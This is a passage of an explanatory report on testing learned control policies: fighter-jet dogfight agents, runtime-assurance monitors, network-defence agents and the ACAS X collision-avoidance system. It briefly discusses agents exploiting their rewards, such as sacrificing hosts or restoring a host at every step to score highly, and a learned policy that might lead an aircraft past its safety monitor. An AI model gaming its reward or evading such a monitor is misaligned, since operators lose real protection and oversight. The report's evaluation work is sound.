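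An untrained agent would almost never point its nose accurately enough to score, so it would have nothing to learn from. Pope and colleagues therefore added rewards for intermediate achievements, a technique called reward shaping, and used fighter pilots' advice to design them. They trained the agent in four steps:

1. They trained three separate policies for up to a month. One earned rewards for getting behind the opponent and staying there. The other two earned rewards for aiming at the opponent from any direction, including head-on. The more aggressive of these got extra reward for close shots.
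2. They froze the three policies and trained a fourth network for up to a week to choose, ten times a second, which of them should fly. Its reward closely followed the contest's damage rule.
3. They started with easy scripted opponents and then added harder ones, including earlier versions of the agent. The agent met the opponents that gave it most trouble more often.
4. They compared 13 versions of the agent over 100 bouts against each of three opponents, and entered the version with the largest surplus of wins over losses.

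The three opponents in the last step were an earlier version of the agent and its own two shooting policies, which Pope and colleagues chose because they resembled rivals' earlier agents. The chosen version won 191 bouts against these opponents and lost 57. It then lost the final to Heron, which was more aggressive than any of the three.

Pope and colleagues suspect that their training set-up contributed to this defeat. They had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to give the shooting policies more practice, and had left the opponent's remaining health out of the agent's inputs. In the final, their agent tended to break off at about 800 feet to gain a better position for later, while Heron's agent kept attacking head-on and often won with little health remaining. The physics was the same in training and in the contest, so a policy can fail to transfer even between settings that use the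 same simulated physics.

A change of computer could also turn a win into a loss. The same network produced outputs that differed by about a millionth on a different type of graphics processor, which at 50 decisions a second soon put the aircraft on a different path. The team reduced the problem by cutting off extra decimal places in the agent's inputs and outputs during training. A deployer would therefore need to test a policy on the hardware that will run it in the aircraft.

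### What the contest left out

The programme manager, Dan Javorsek, warned after the event that the result needed many "caveats and disclaimers", as C4ISRNET's *AI algorithm defeats human fighter pilot in simulated dogfight* (2020) reported. The contest differed from real air combat in several ways:

- **Sensing.** The agents always knew exactly where the opponent was. A real pilot has to work this out by eye and from imperfect sensors.
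- **Damage.** An agent that finished with a sliver of health won outright. An air force would not want to trade a badly damaged aircraft for every victory.
- **Safety rules.** Sandboxx's *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* reports that Heron's head-on passes would have broken the rules for practice dogfights between real aircraft.
- **Structural limits.** According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the programme's early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe.
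- **The human pilot's conditions.** The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset, used a joystick and felt none of the forces of flight. The display did offer some help, such as an icon pointing towards an opponent who was out of view.
- **Other forces.** Each bout had two aircraft, with no missiles, wingmen or defences on the ground.

Five bouts are also a small sample. An agent with a 70% chance of winning each bout would win five in a row about one time in six. Heron's record against other programs is better evidence of its strength in simulated dogfights. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports 213 kills and 16 deaths, or about one death for every 13 kills. That loss rate is excellent in a simulator but would be heavy for an air force.

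### From the simulator to a real F-16

The agents' next aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force had modified so that software could fly it. The teams approached live combat in stages, a standard practice in flight testing. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes how they first ran each agent's software with a simulated aircraft, then tested it with the flight hardware connected to a simulation, and finally flew it. Each stage adds only a few new sources of error, so engineers can find the cause of a failure more easily and usually before it can hurt anyone.

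DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in December 2022. Agents from four organisations flew the X-62A against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons. DARPA had planned to fly the agents on smaller aircraft first, but skipped that stage and saved a year or more.

In 2023 the agents flew against real F-16s flown by human pilots. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the agents began with defensive manoeuvres to establish that the flights were safe, and only then moved on to attacks. In the head-on attacks, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch off the agent at any time, but never had to during the dogfights.

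The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Because the software kept changing, the flights do not count as 21 trials of a single fixed policy. Even 21 trials of one policy without a failure would not rule out a high failure rate. The flight count is also uncertain, since Kohler gives 21 as the total and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfights began.

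The programme disclosed little about the sim-to-real gap. Ryan Hefron, then its manager, said that the first flights had no major problems but showed "some differences compared to simulation-based results". In its account, DARPA did not specify which measurements differed, by how much, or whether the agents fought worse as a result. Hefron also declined to say who won the live dogfights, because the results were classified. The public therefore knows that the agents could fly a fighter in close combat without a safety pilot stepping in, but not whether they fought well.

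The flight tests also kept much of the simulated contest's perfect information, so they left part of the gap between simulation and reality untested. Search, an Air Force test pilot, points out that the agents on the X-62A received data about the adversary aircraft directly and did not have to detect the aircraft with sensors. The adversaries were also cooperative, and nobody was jamming signals.

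### How domain randomisation works

A simulator's figures for drag, engine response or sensor error are only estimates, and a policy trained on one set of figures may come to depend on them. Domain randomisation is a method of training the policy on many different sets:

1. Engineers list the quantities they are unsure about. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Maneuver Control of a Variable-Pitch MAV* (2025), which concerns a very small aircraft, these were sensor noise and the aircraft characteristics that the researchers had estimated from measurements.
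2. They choose a range for each quantity, such as 30% either side of the best estimate.
3. At the start of each episode, the simulator picks a random value from each range. The policy usually does not receive these values, so it has to fly well without knowing exactly which version of the aircraft it has.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average return over all these versions.
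5. Engineers may start with narrow ranges and widen them as the policy improves, so that it can learn basic control first.

Written as a formula, training tries to maximise:

J(π) = E<sub>ξ∼P</sub>[R(π, ξ)]

Here ξ is one set of values, P is the distribution the simulator draws them from, and R(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π with those values. Researchers hope the real aircraft will resemble one of the versions seen in training. *CAD2RL* (2016), an early study of indoor drone flight, argues for wide ranges because they are more likely to include the real conditions.

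Even very wide ranges do not cover effects the simulator lacks, such as ice on the wings. Because J is an average, a policy can score well overall but fail under some combinations of conditions, such as a heavy aircraft with a slow engine.

Wide ranges also have a drawback, because a policy that must suit every version of an aircraft may fly none of them as well as it could. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small drone that intercepted a target in real flight after training with variations of up to 30%. The researchers took this figure from earlier work, found that such wide variation reduced performance, and were not certain that the drone needed it. They stopped developing other policies once one had flown successfully, so the point at which transfer fails is still unknown. The policy also beat conventional controllers in simulation, but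 those controllers were never flown, so the comparison may not hold in real flight.

The Air Force tried domain randomisation on the X-62A in 2025, in a project called Have Remy. The agents had to evade missiles, which were simulated even during the live flights. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents in simplified, randomised simulations and moved the best on to more realistic ones. At least five agents then flew the real aircraft, over about half a dozen flights. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points (individual planned tests within those flights) and describes the transfer from simulation as robust.

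The agents mostly flew as expected, but some of their manoeuvres surprised the crew. To turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats. This could have been an unusual but effective tactic or a sign that the policy was responding badly to the real aircraft. Engineers could find out which by running the same scenario from the same starting point in the simulator and comparing the two flights. Lockheed Martin had software to monitor how closely the agents reproduced their simulated performance, and its engineers could recreate the real flights in simulation. However, the company has not published figures for the difference between simulated and real performance.

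Participants told Aerospace America that the project was meant to test the training method, and that in some scenarios no aircraft could have escaped. The project therefore supports a claim about the algorithm, that this way of training can produce agents able to fly a real fighter, but it does not provide a success rate for any individual agent.

### How runtime assurance works

Domain randomisation makes dangerous behaviour less likely, but it doesn't limit what a policy can do. Runtime assurance adds a limit by using a separate, simpler safety system that monitors the controller and overrides it when necessary. F-16s already have such a system, which rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

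That system takes over completely when it detects danger. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual system, called Guardrails, on the X-62A. It works as follows:

1. Engineers express each limit as a safety margin, h, that is positive when the aircraft is safe. For a minimum altitude of 18,700 feet, h is the current altitude minus 18,700.
2. They choose a backup manoeuvre that should always lead back to safety. In these tests it was a level turn through 180 degrees.
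3. During flight, the system keeps predicting what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began immediately. It finds the smallest margin along that path and checks that the aircraft would complete the turn.
4. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup command. The smaller the predicted margin, the more weight the backup gets.

The predicted margin from the current state x is:

h<sub>I</sub>(x) = min{ h<sub>b</sub>(φ<sub>b</sub>(T, x)), min<sub>0≤θ≤T</sub> h(φ<sub>b</sub>(θ, x)) }

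Here φ<sub>b</sub>(θ, x) is the predicted state after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, T is how far ahead the system looks, and h<sub>b</sub> is positive once the turn is complete. The command that reaches the aircraft is:

u = (1 − λ) u<sub>pilot</sub> + λ u<sub>backup</sub>, with λ = e<sup>−β max(0, h<sub>I</sub>)</sup>

The constant β sets how early the system steps in. If β is 0.01 per foot, the backup command gets less than 1% of the weight at a predicted margin of 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet, and full control at zero. If the model of the aircraft is accurate, the aircraft cannot cross the limit, because the backup manoeuvre is fully in control by the time the margin reaches zero and is safe from that point on.

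Guardrails belongs to a family of methods based on control barrier functions, which are safety margins that a controller can always keep from falling below zero. A more common version chooses the command closest to the pilot's that satisfies this condition:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α(h) shrinks to zero as h does, so the aircraft may approach a limit quickly from far away but only slowly when it is near. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, tested this version in simulation. They note that simply capping the commands at what an aircraft can physically do removes the formal guarantee. Guardrails addresses this problem with a backup manoeuvre that already stays within those caps.

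### What the Guardrails tests show about a learned pilot

In September 2024, Guardrails completed 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits, for example by banking towards a forbidden area or diving towards the minimum altitude. The system kept the aircraft within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden area.

The runtime assurance system was less exact in limiting the forces on the aircraft. The engineers had set a limit of 4 g, or four times the force of gravity, and the measured force exceeded it by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to their model, which simplifies how the real controls respond. A runtime assurance system also protects only against the dangers its designers have listed, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Singletary and colleagues suggest that further limits, such as one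 on the aircraft's pitch, might prevent this.

These results are relevant to a learned pilot because the mathematical guarantee does not depend on the pilot's skill or intentions. A human who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a reasonable substitute for a policy that makes bad decisions. But 14 tests cover few of the command sequences a policy could produce, and an adversarial policy might lead the aircraft into situations that no test pilot would think of.

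A learned policy might also perform differently with the safety system switched on. A policy trained without Guardrails would have no experience of the system changing the usual effect of its commands near a limit. The aircraft could stay safe but lose the fight. Engineers could reduce this risk by including the safety system in training, and would then have to test the two together.

The tests did not include avoiding other aircraft, although collisions are a major danger in dogfights. Singletary and colleagues leave this to future work. Guardrails also could not stop a policy from attacking the wrong target unless someone found a way to express that mistake as a measurable margin.

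Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that an Air Force project called HAVE HOLIDAYS installed another company's agent on the X-62A in April 2026 and tested improved safety rules for autonomous aircraft. Kohler does not say how often the rules had to override an agent, or whether they always worked.

### Live sensors and combat beyond visual range

A parallel project, HAVE HEAT, dealt with the missing sensors. An infrared pod on the X-62A tracked a real T-38 jet, and an agent used its data to steer into an intercept position. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that earlier tests had relied more on simulated target data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights, and one of the company's executives said that the AI had worked "effectively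 and reliably". The company did not state how many attempts the agent made or whether the T-38 tried to escape, so readers cannot work out a success rate from the 27 intercepts.

Agents have also flown ordinary fighters. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, under a programme called VENOM. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. In November, Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported that the Swedish manufacturer Saab had flown its own agents in beyond-visual-range scenarios on the Gripen E, a fighter already in service.

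Combat beyond visual range is harder to learn and to test than a dogfight. The aircraft may be tens of miles apart, several may fight on each side, and each side sees only part of the situation. *Search* lists ways sensors can mislead an agent. Warning receivers can report threats that do not exist, infrared cameras can lose a target against the sky, and without satellite navigation an aircraft's estimate of its own position can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more.

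Published research on learning this kind of combat still simplifies it heavily. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) trained agents for simulated fights between two pairs of aircraft that started 20 to 60 nautical miles apart. The learned policy controlled only the attack, while hand-written rules handled tasks such as avoiding collisions and returning to base, which makes the system easier to inspect. Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings recognised tactics from their own training, including mutual support. But all the aircraft stayed at one altitude, and the agents' opponents followed fixed rules. Dantas and colleagues warn that the policy may have learned to beat only predictable opponents.

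Flight tests do not fully solve this problem, because testers do not fire live missiles at crewed aircraft to check whether an agent can evade them. In Have Remy, software simulated the missile during real flights, so any score for evading it would have depended on the missile model as well as on the flying. A complete validation would also need evidence that the missile model matches real missiles.

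### Demonstrations and measured reliability

A demonstration shows that a system can do something at least once. Measuring reliability takes a count of attempts and failures by an unchanged system under stated conditions. The public accounts of the flight tests contain much more of the first kind of evidence than the second:

| Flight tests | What the public accounts report | What a reliability estimate would still need |
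|---|---|---|
| ACE dogfights, 2023 | No use of the safety switch in the dogfights | Number of dogfights, results, and which software version flew each one |
| Have Remy, 2025 | More than 100 test points with at least five agents | Results for each agent, compared with simulation |
| HAVE HEAT, 2026 | 27 intercepts over eight flights | Number of attempts and the target's behaviour |
| VENOM F-16, 2026 | An agent controlled a standard F-16 | Number of flights, tasks and pilot interventions |
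| Gripen E, 2026 | Agents flew scenarios beyond visual range | Number of flights and results |

The armed forces may have much of this information and good reasons to keep some of it secret. A government buyer with access to the classified results could reach a firmer conclusion than the public can. Press releases alone give a legislator evidence that the technology can work, but not of how often it does.

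Pilots' confidence in the agents cannot replace this information. ACE also studied whether pilots trusted an AI to handle a dogfight while they managed the wider battle, and fitted training jets with sensors that recorded the pilots' physical responses. Such measurements can show whether a pilot will rely on the system but not whether the system is reliable, and a pilot who trusts an unreliable agent may be slow to switch it off.

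When DARPA announced the VENOM flights, its programme manager, James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI". The agency plans to investigate them with the converted F-16s, in tests with several aircraft and increasingly complex scenarios.

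## Computer network defence: when the simulator does not represent the task

Researchers who train programs to defend computer networks have to invent much of what they simulate, because no fixed laws describe how office staff use a network or how an intruder moves through it. A policy can therefore defend the simulated network very well and still be of little use in a real one. By contrast, engineers can check a flight simulator against measurements from a real aircraft, and the laws of flight do not change.

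### A simulated office network

Much of this research uses the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions run by a defence research partnership of five countries, including the United States and Britain. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the challenges aim to develop defenders that can counter many different attackers. The second challenge, CAGE 2, is among the most widely used. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2.

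The simulated network has 13 computers, or hosts. Five are user machines, four belong to an enterprise group (one of them is the defender's own), and four belong to an operational group that includes a critical server. The attacker starts on a user machine and tries to reach the critical server and disrupt it. An episode lasts up to 100 steps, and each step has the same parts:

- The defender observes whether the attacker has just scanned or broken into each host, and how much access the attacker seems to have there.
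- It picks one action. It can do nothing, analyse a host, place a decoy service on it, remove an intruder who has only limited access, or restore the host to a clean copy. Restoring gets rid of any intruder but interrupts the host's work.
- The attacker follows one of two scripts. B-line heads straight for the critical server, and Meander tries to take over the whole network on the way.
- The reward subtracts 0.1 for each compromised user machine or ordinary operational host, 1 for each compromised enterprise host, 1 if the critical server is compromised, 10 for each disruption of that server, and 1 for each restore.

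A perfect score is 0. If the attacker holds two user machines and one enterprise host while the defender restores another host, the step scores −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its users care about. A company wants a defender that keeps intruders out and lets its staff work. A CAGE 2 score measures how well a defender copes with two scripted attackers on 13 simulated hosts, which differs from the company's goal in several ways.

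Unlike the attackers in Go, neither attacker adapts to the defender. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026), which still uses CAGE 2, describes a third attacker that starts as Meander and switches to B-line at a random moment. That makes the attacker less predictable but adds no new tactics. The simulated network is also small, and its layout never changes, whereas a real company adds and removes machines all the time.

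The simulated alerts are unrealistically reliable. MiniCAGE hides 5% of break-ins from the defender at first, but false alarms are a bigger problem in practice. The CAGE 2 scenario describes ordinary users who set off false alarms, but *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response* (2024) reports that the official evaluation leaves these users out. Without them, interrupting a host disrupts nobody's work. Restoring a host loses the defender 1 point whether the machine is idle or running the payroll. The later CAGE 4 challenge subtracts points when simulated users cannot do their work, according to *Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024).

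CAGE 2 also had programming errors. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that only some kinds of break-in reliably triggered the penalty and that some break-ins did not appear in the defender's observations. Correcting such errors helps verify the simulator but does not validate it, because the corrected version still does not simulate any users.

### Eleven pitfalls in 66 papers

McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) to computer security. They chose papers that appeared in leading venues or had many citations, and two reviewers independently checked each one for 11 pitfalls.

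| Pitfall | Papers clearly affected | Papers partly affected | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence that learning had levelled off before training stopped | 28 | 19 | 71% |
| Missing training settings | 21 | 24 | 68% |
| Too little analysis of differences between training runs | 38 | 6 | 67% |
| Treating incomplete information as complete | 20 | 20 | 61% |
| Unclear description of the simulated task | 4 | 35 | 59% |
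| Ignoring changes in attackers or systems | 23 | 13 | 55% |
| Not separating what the agent learned from advantages built into the environment | 15 | 18 | 50% |
| Not justifying reinforcement learning over simpler methods | 8 | 21 | 44% |
| An oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 | 41% |
| A model that does not fit the security task | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| Assumptions that real use cannot meet | 10 | 9 | 29% |

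Every paper had at least two pitfalls. The average was 5.8 including partial cases and about three without them. Only seven of the papers concern autonomous network defence. The others cover subjects such as malware and intrusion detection.

A paper that omits its training settings may still describe a good policy. To find out how much the pitfalls can change results, McFadden and colleagues ran controlled experiments. The largest effect came from changing the attacker in MiniCAGE:

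| Attacker in training | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 |

Researchers who trained and tested only against B-line would report −19.0, and their readers would not learn that the same defender did more than five times worse against Meander. Training against both attackers, which resembles domain randomisation, improved the worst result. But defenders trained this way scored worse than each specialist did against the attacker it was trained on. In tests that mixed the two attackers, the defenders trained on both averaged −60.2, hardly better than the −61.4 of those trained on B-line alone.

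An assumption about timing mattered almost as much. A simulator that works in steps has to let one side move first, although real intruders do not take turns. Defenders trained to move first scored −17.2 when they did so and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Defenders trained to move second were much less sensitive to the order, scoring −15.8 when they moved second and −21.0 when they moved first. The order is easy to miss, and even McFadden and colleagues describe MiniCAGE's standard order as defender first in one place and attacker first in another.

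An oversimplified test can also hide the difference between a good agent and a poor one. McFadden and colleagues trained two versions of a program that checks websites for a common database flaw, but trained only one of them on sites that filter suspicious input. On sites without filters, that version found 88.5% of the flaws and the other found 88.7%. On sites with filters, the harder and more realistic case, they found 41.1% and 29.8% respectively.

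Some of an agent's success may also come from the actions its designers gave it. In an experiment with a malware detector, an agent that chose actions at random achieved much of what the trained agents did. Without that baseline, readers would attribute too much of the trained agents' success to learning.

The evidence for some other pitfalls is weaker. Giving one agent a more precise description of its situation raised its success rate from 75.2% to 85.3% over 20 runs, but the 95% intervals (59–91% and 77–94%) overlap widely.

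### When a higher reward means a worse defence

CAGE 2 has a dense reward, which gives the agent feedback on many things at almost every step. A sparse reward responds only to a few important outcomes. Dense rewards usually speed up learning, but they also force designers to assign a numerical value to everything the reward covers. In CAGE 2, one restore carries the same penalty as leaving a user machine compromised for ten steps.

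Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, compared the two kinds of reward. They trained 25 agents with each reward in each set-up and tested every frozen policy for 1,000 episodes. Since agents trained on different rewards have no common scale, they counted compromised hosts instead:

Score<sub>GT</sub>(t) = max(m<sub>t</sub><sup>intra</sup>, m<sub>t</sub><sup>end</sup>)

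Here m<sub>t</sub><sup>intra</sup> is the number of compromised hosts partway through step t, and m<sub>t</sub><sup>end</sup> is the number at the end. If the attacker holds three hosts and the defender then cleans one, the score for that step is 3, but a reward calculated at the end of the step would reflect only two. Lower scores are better.

In MiniCAGE, the best sparse reward gave the agent 1 point for each step in which the attacker had not spread beyond its starting point. The table compares agents trained with this reward to agents trained with CAGE 2's own reward.

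| Average result | Sparse reward | CAGE 2's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 2 reward per step | −1.37 | −0.99 |
| Compromised hosts per step | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Compromised hosts per step, worst 5% of results | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Attacker gains full control of an enterprise host, per episode | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Attacker disrupts the critical server, per episode | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Restores per episode | 66 | 86 |

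The agents trained on CAGE 2's reward scored higher on it but let the attacker take full control of enterprise hosts about 17 times as often. They also protected the critical server better, and their worst results, measured with conditional value at risk, were less bad. Bates and colleagues suggest that these agents may have learned to protect the server by sacrificing the enterprise hosts, a strategy the researchers consider untenable in a real network. An owner who cared only about the server might disagree, so the owner has to decide whether that sacrifice is acceptable before anyone can say which policy is better.

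The case for sparse rewards is stronger in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator in which Bates and colleagues used networks of 2 to 50 hosts. Defenders trained with a reward of +1 for a clean network and −1 for a completely compromised one left 2.0 hosts compromised on average, compared with more than six for those trained with dense rewards. Defenders trained with a sparse reward that only punished complete compromise did worst, with an average of 10.3 hosts compromised. As a defender improves, it rarely loses the whole network, so this reward gives it little to learn from.

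Bates and colleagues also adapted two of Chan and colleagues' measures of reliability. Scores fluctuated less during training with sparse rewards, although the published formula does not adjust for the larger numbers that dense rewards produce. Results for consistency between training runs were mixed, and in MiniCAGE the agents trained on CAGE 2's own reward were more consistent than those trained on the best sparse reward.

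Even the count of compromised hosts does not measure how much the defence disrupts a company's work. When the attacker moved first in Yawning Titan, agents trained on a sparse reward earned the maximum 100 points, although the attacker held 0.9 hosts per step before the defender responded. The agents achieved this by restoring a host at every step. Neither the reward nor the count penalised these restorations, which in a real company would keep taking machines away from staff.

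### What carried over to emulated networks

An emulated network runs real operating systems and software on virtual machines, usually with scripted users and attackers. This makes it much more realistic than a simulator like CAGE 2, but much slower. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained defenders in a simulator and then tested them on 37 virtual machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. An automated tool attacked the network for two hours per episode, and the defender could shut down a host or cut it off from other parts of the network.

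The team added up the cost of compromised hosts and the cost of hosts that the defender had taken out of service. With simulated users at work, the average costs were:

| Defender | Attacker following a direct route | Attacker exploring widely |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Hand-written rule that reacts to every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained with perfect alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
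| Agent trained with 1% false and 1% missed alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The agent trained with perfect alerts let the attacker do relatively little damage, but it shut down so much of the network that its total penalty was higher than any other defender's. Adding errors to the alerts in training cut that penalty by more than a third against one attacker and by more than half against the other. This is direct evidence that perfect alerts had made the simulator a poor guide to the emulated network.

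Some of the training carried over. The agent trained with alert errors beat the hand-written rule on the emulated network without retraining, and removing up to three hosts did not significantly change its costs. But against the attacker on the direct route, doing nothing cost half as much as using the agent. The agent's advantage over doing nothing against the exploring attacker is uncertain, because its costs varied widely over few episodes. The human operators' averages are also rough, because there were only five of them, but they handled false alarms far better than any of the programs.

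Training directly in an emulated network avoids having to transfer the agent from a simulator. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) did this with a network of eight hosts. Their agent learned to predict how the network would respond and then practised mostly on its own predictions, so it needed less of the slow interaction with the network itself. An episode took about eight minutes, so even eight copies of the network running for three days could provide at most about 430,000 steps, compared with the 2.5 million that Bates and colleagues used in MiniCAGE.

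After three days, the agent's average loss was 48 against a cautious attacker and 38 against a bolder one. A hand-written defence lost 138 and 88, and Rainbow, the method from the Atari comparisons, lost 102 and 76. The comparison with Rainbow was not quite equal, because only the new agent learned from a record of what the attacker had done. A company under real attack would not have that record. The agent also faced the same two scripted attackers in training and testing. It sometimes isolated and rebooted machines repeatedly while it was unsure which attacker it faced.

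### Validating the simulator

The emulated tests suggest several checks that a buyer could ask for before relying on simulated results:

1. Measure the alerts on a network with nobody attacking it. Nyberg and colleagues found that each type of alert was false in 1.7% of time steps on average without users and 3.3% with them, well above the 1% they had used in training.
2. Test whether actions have the effects that the simulator assumes. In the Swedish network, some shutdown commands failed. An early version of the command to isolate a host also cut off its alerts, which left the defender blind, and simulated users switched machines back on after the defender had turned them off.
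3. Include a defender that does nothing. During some early rounds, a fault left the attack tool largely ineffective, and the team credited its defenders with stopping the attack. They discovered the mistake only when they compared the defenders with one that did nothing. From then on, they ran the attack without a defender once a day to confirm that it worked.
4. Run the same frozen policies in the simulator and the emulated network, and compare both their scores and their ranking. Du and Kiekintveld cite an early test of CAGE's underlying simulator in which policies succeeded only 66% of the time after moving to the matching emulator.
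5. Ask the network's owner what an interruption costs, and check whether the ranking depends on the answer. In the Swedish test with users present, damage by the attacker on the direct route would have to count about 3.4 times as much, relative to interruptions, before the best trained agent matched doing nothing.

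## Aircraft collision avoidance: showing that rare failures are rare enough

Designers of aircraft collision avoidance systems have a better start than designers of network defenders because they can base their simulators on radar recordings of how real aircraft approach one another. But the failures they need to measure almost never happen. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the risk for jet airliners at one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours.

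Large airliners carry a warning system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS follows a long list of hand-written rules. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one pilot obeyed a controller's instruction to descend instead of the system's advice to climb, and TCAS did not reverse its advice to the other pilot. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has since developed a successor, ACAS X. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) lists its versions, including ACAS Xa for airliners and ACAS Xu for large drones.

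### A policy computed from a model

ACAS Xa looks up its advice in a table. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how engineers compute the table:

1. They divide the possible positions and speeds of two aircraft into as many as 10 million states.
2. They build a probabilistic model of what happens next in each state after each possible piece of advice, allowing for pilots who respond late.
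3. They assign a large cost to a near-collision and small costs to advising the pilot, reversing the advice or strengthening it.
4. A computer works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. In each state, it adds the cost of each piece of advice to the average cost of the states that may follow, weighted by their probability, and stores the cheapest option.

Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a near-collision and 2 for advising a climb. If advising a climb leaves a 1.0% risk of a near-collision, its expected penalty is 12. Giving no advice, with a 1.5% risk, has an expected penalty of 15, so the system advises a climb. If the risk without advice were 1.1%, the expected penalty would be 11 and the system would give no advice.

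This method, dynamic programming, is related to reinforcement learning. Both are ways to find the policy with the highest expected reward, but no agent learned ACAS Xa's policy by trial and error, because the computer had all the probabilities from the start. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, describes dynamic programming as offline reinforcement learning for a completely known system. It adds that real airspace is not completely known and that the designers had to revise the costs repeatedly after seeing how the system behaved.

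ACAS Xa can therefore fail for some of the same reasons as a learned policy. For example, the early model left out approaches to parallel runways, and the system issued 38% more advisories than TCAS during those approaches.

### The tests before acceptance

Kochenderfer and his co-authors replayed more than 100,000 real encounters recorded by radar. Few of these came close to a collision, so the team also used statistical encounter models, which generate new pairs of flight paths resembling those in radar data. A third set of encounters covered specific procedures, such as parallel approaches, and a fourth contained unusually difficult encounters. Over six rounds, the team tested the system on all four sets, compared the results with those of TCAS and adjusted the logic.

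The FAA planned a first flight test for 2013 to show that the new logic worked in existing TCAS hardware and that pilots found its advice acceptable. An FAA chart appears to identify the version flown in 2013 as Run 9. Engineers retuned later versions, so the flights provide little evidence about the final system's collision risk. *ACAS-Xu Initial Self-Separation Flight Tests* (Marston and Baca, 2015) documents separate flights of the drone version in late 2014. In Europe, the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a research partnership, validated successive versions of ACAS Xa in 17 accelerated simulations and one real-time simulation.

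The main safety measure was the probability of a near-collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give these results for one late version:

| Set of encounters | Number simulated | Near-collisions per 10,000 with TCAS | Near-collisions per 10,000 with ACAS Xa | Reduction |
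|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM, based on US radar data | 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

These are rates per simulated encounter, not per flight. The same software had about 100 times as many near-collisions on SA01 as on LLCEM, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which set of encounters produced it. The comparison with TCAS depends less on the choice of set, since ACAS Xa did better on all three.

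The American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018 and dates DO-385, its standard for the airliner version, to 2 October. The European equivalent, EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (2018), describes the system as a last resort against collisions. Unmanned Airspace's *Eurocae, RTCA agencies update minimum standards for airborne collision avoidance* reports that EUROCAE approved a revision in June 2023.

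EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) tested a revised version of ACAS Xa on simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. It found a safety benefit over TCAS of 16–24% when pilots followed the advice and about 47% when one pilot did not. Advisories fell by about 60%. TCAS was still more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a system and both pilots complied. EUROCONTROL judged this difference small compared with the overall benefit and recommended accepting ACAS Xa.

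### The rule of three

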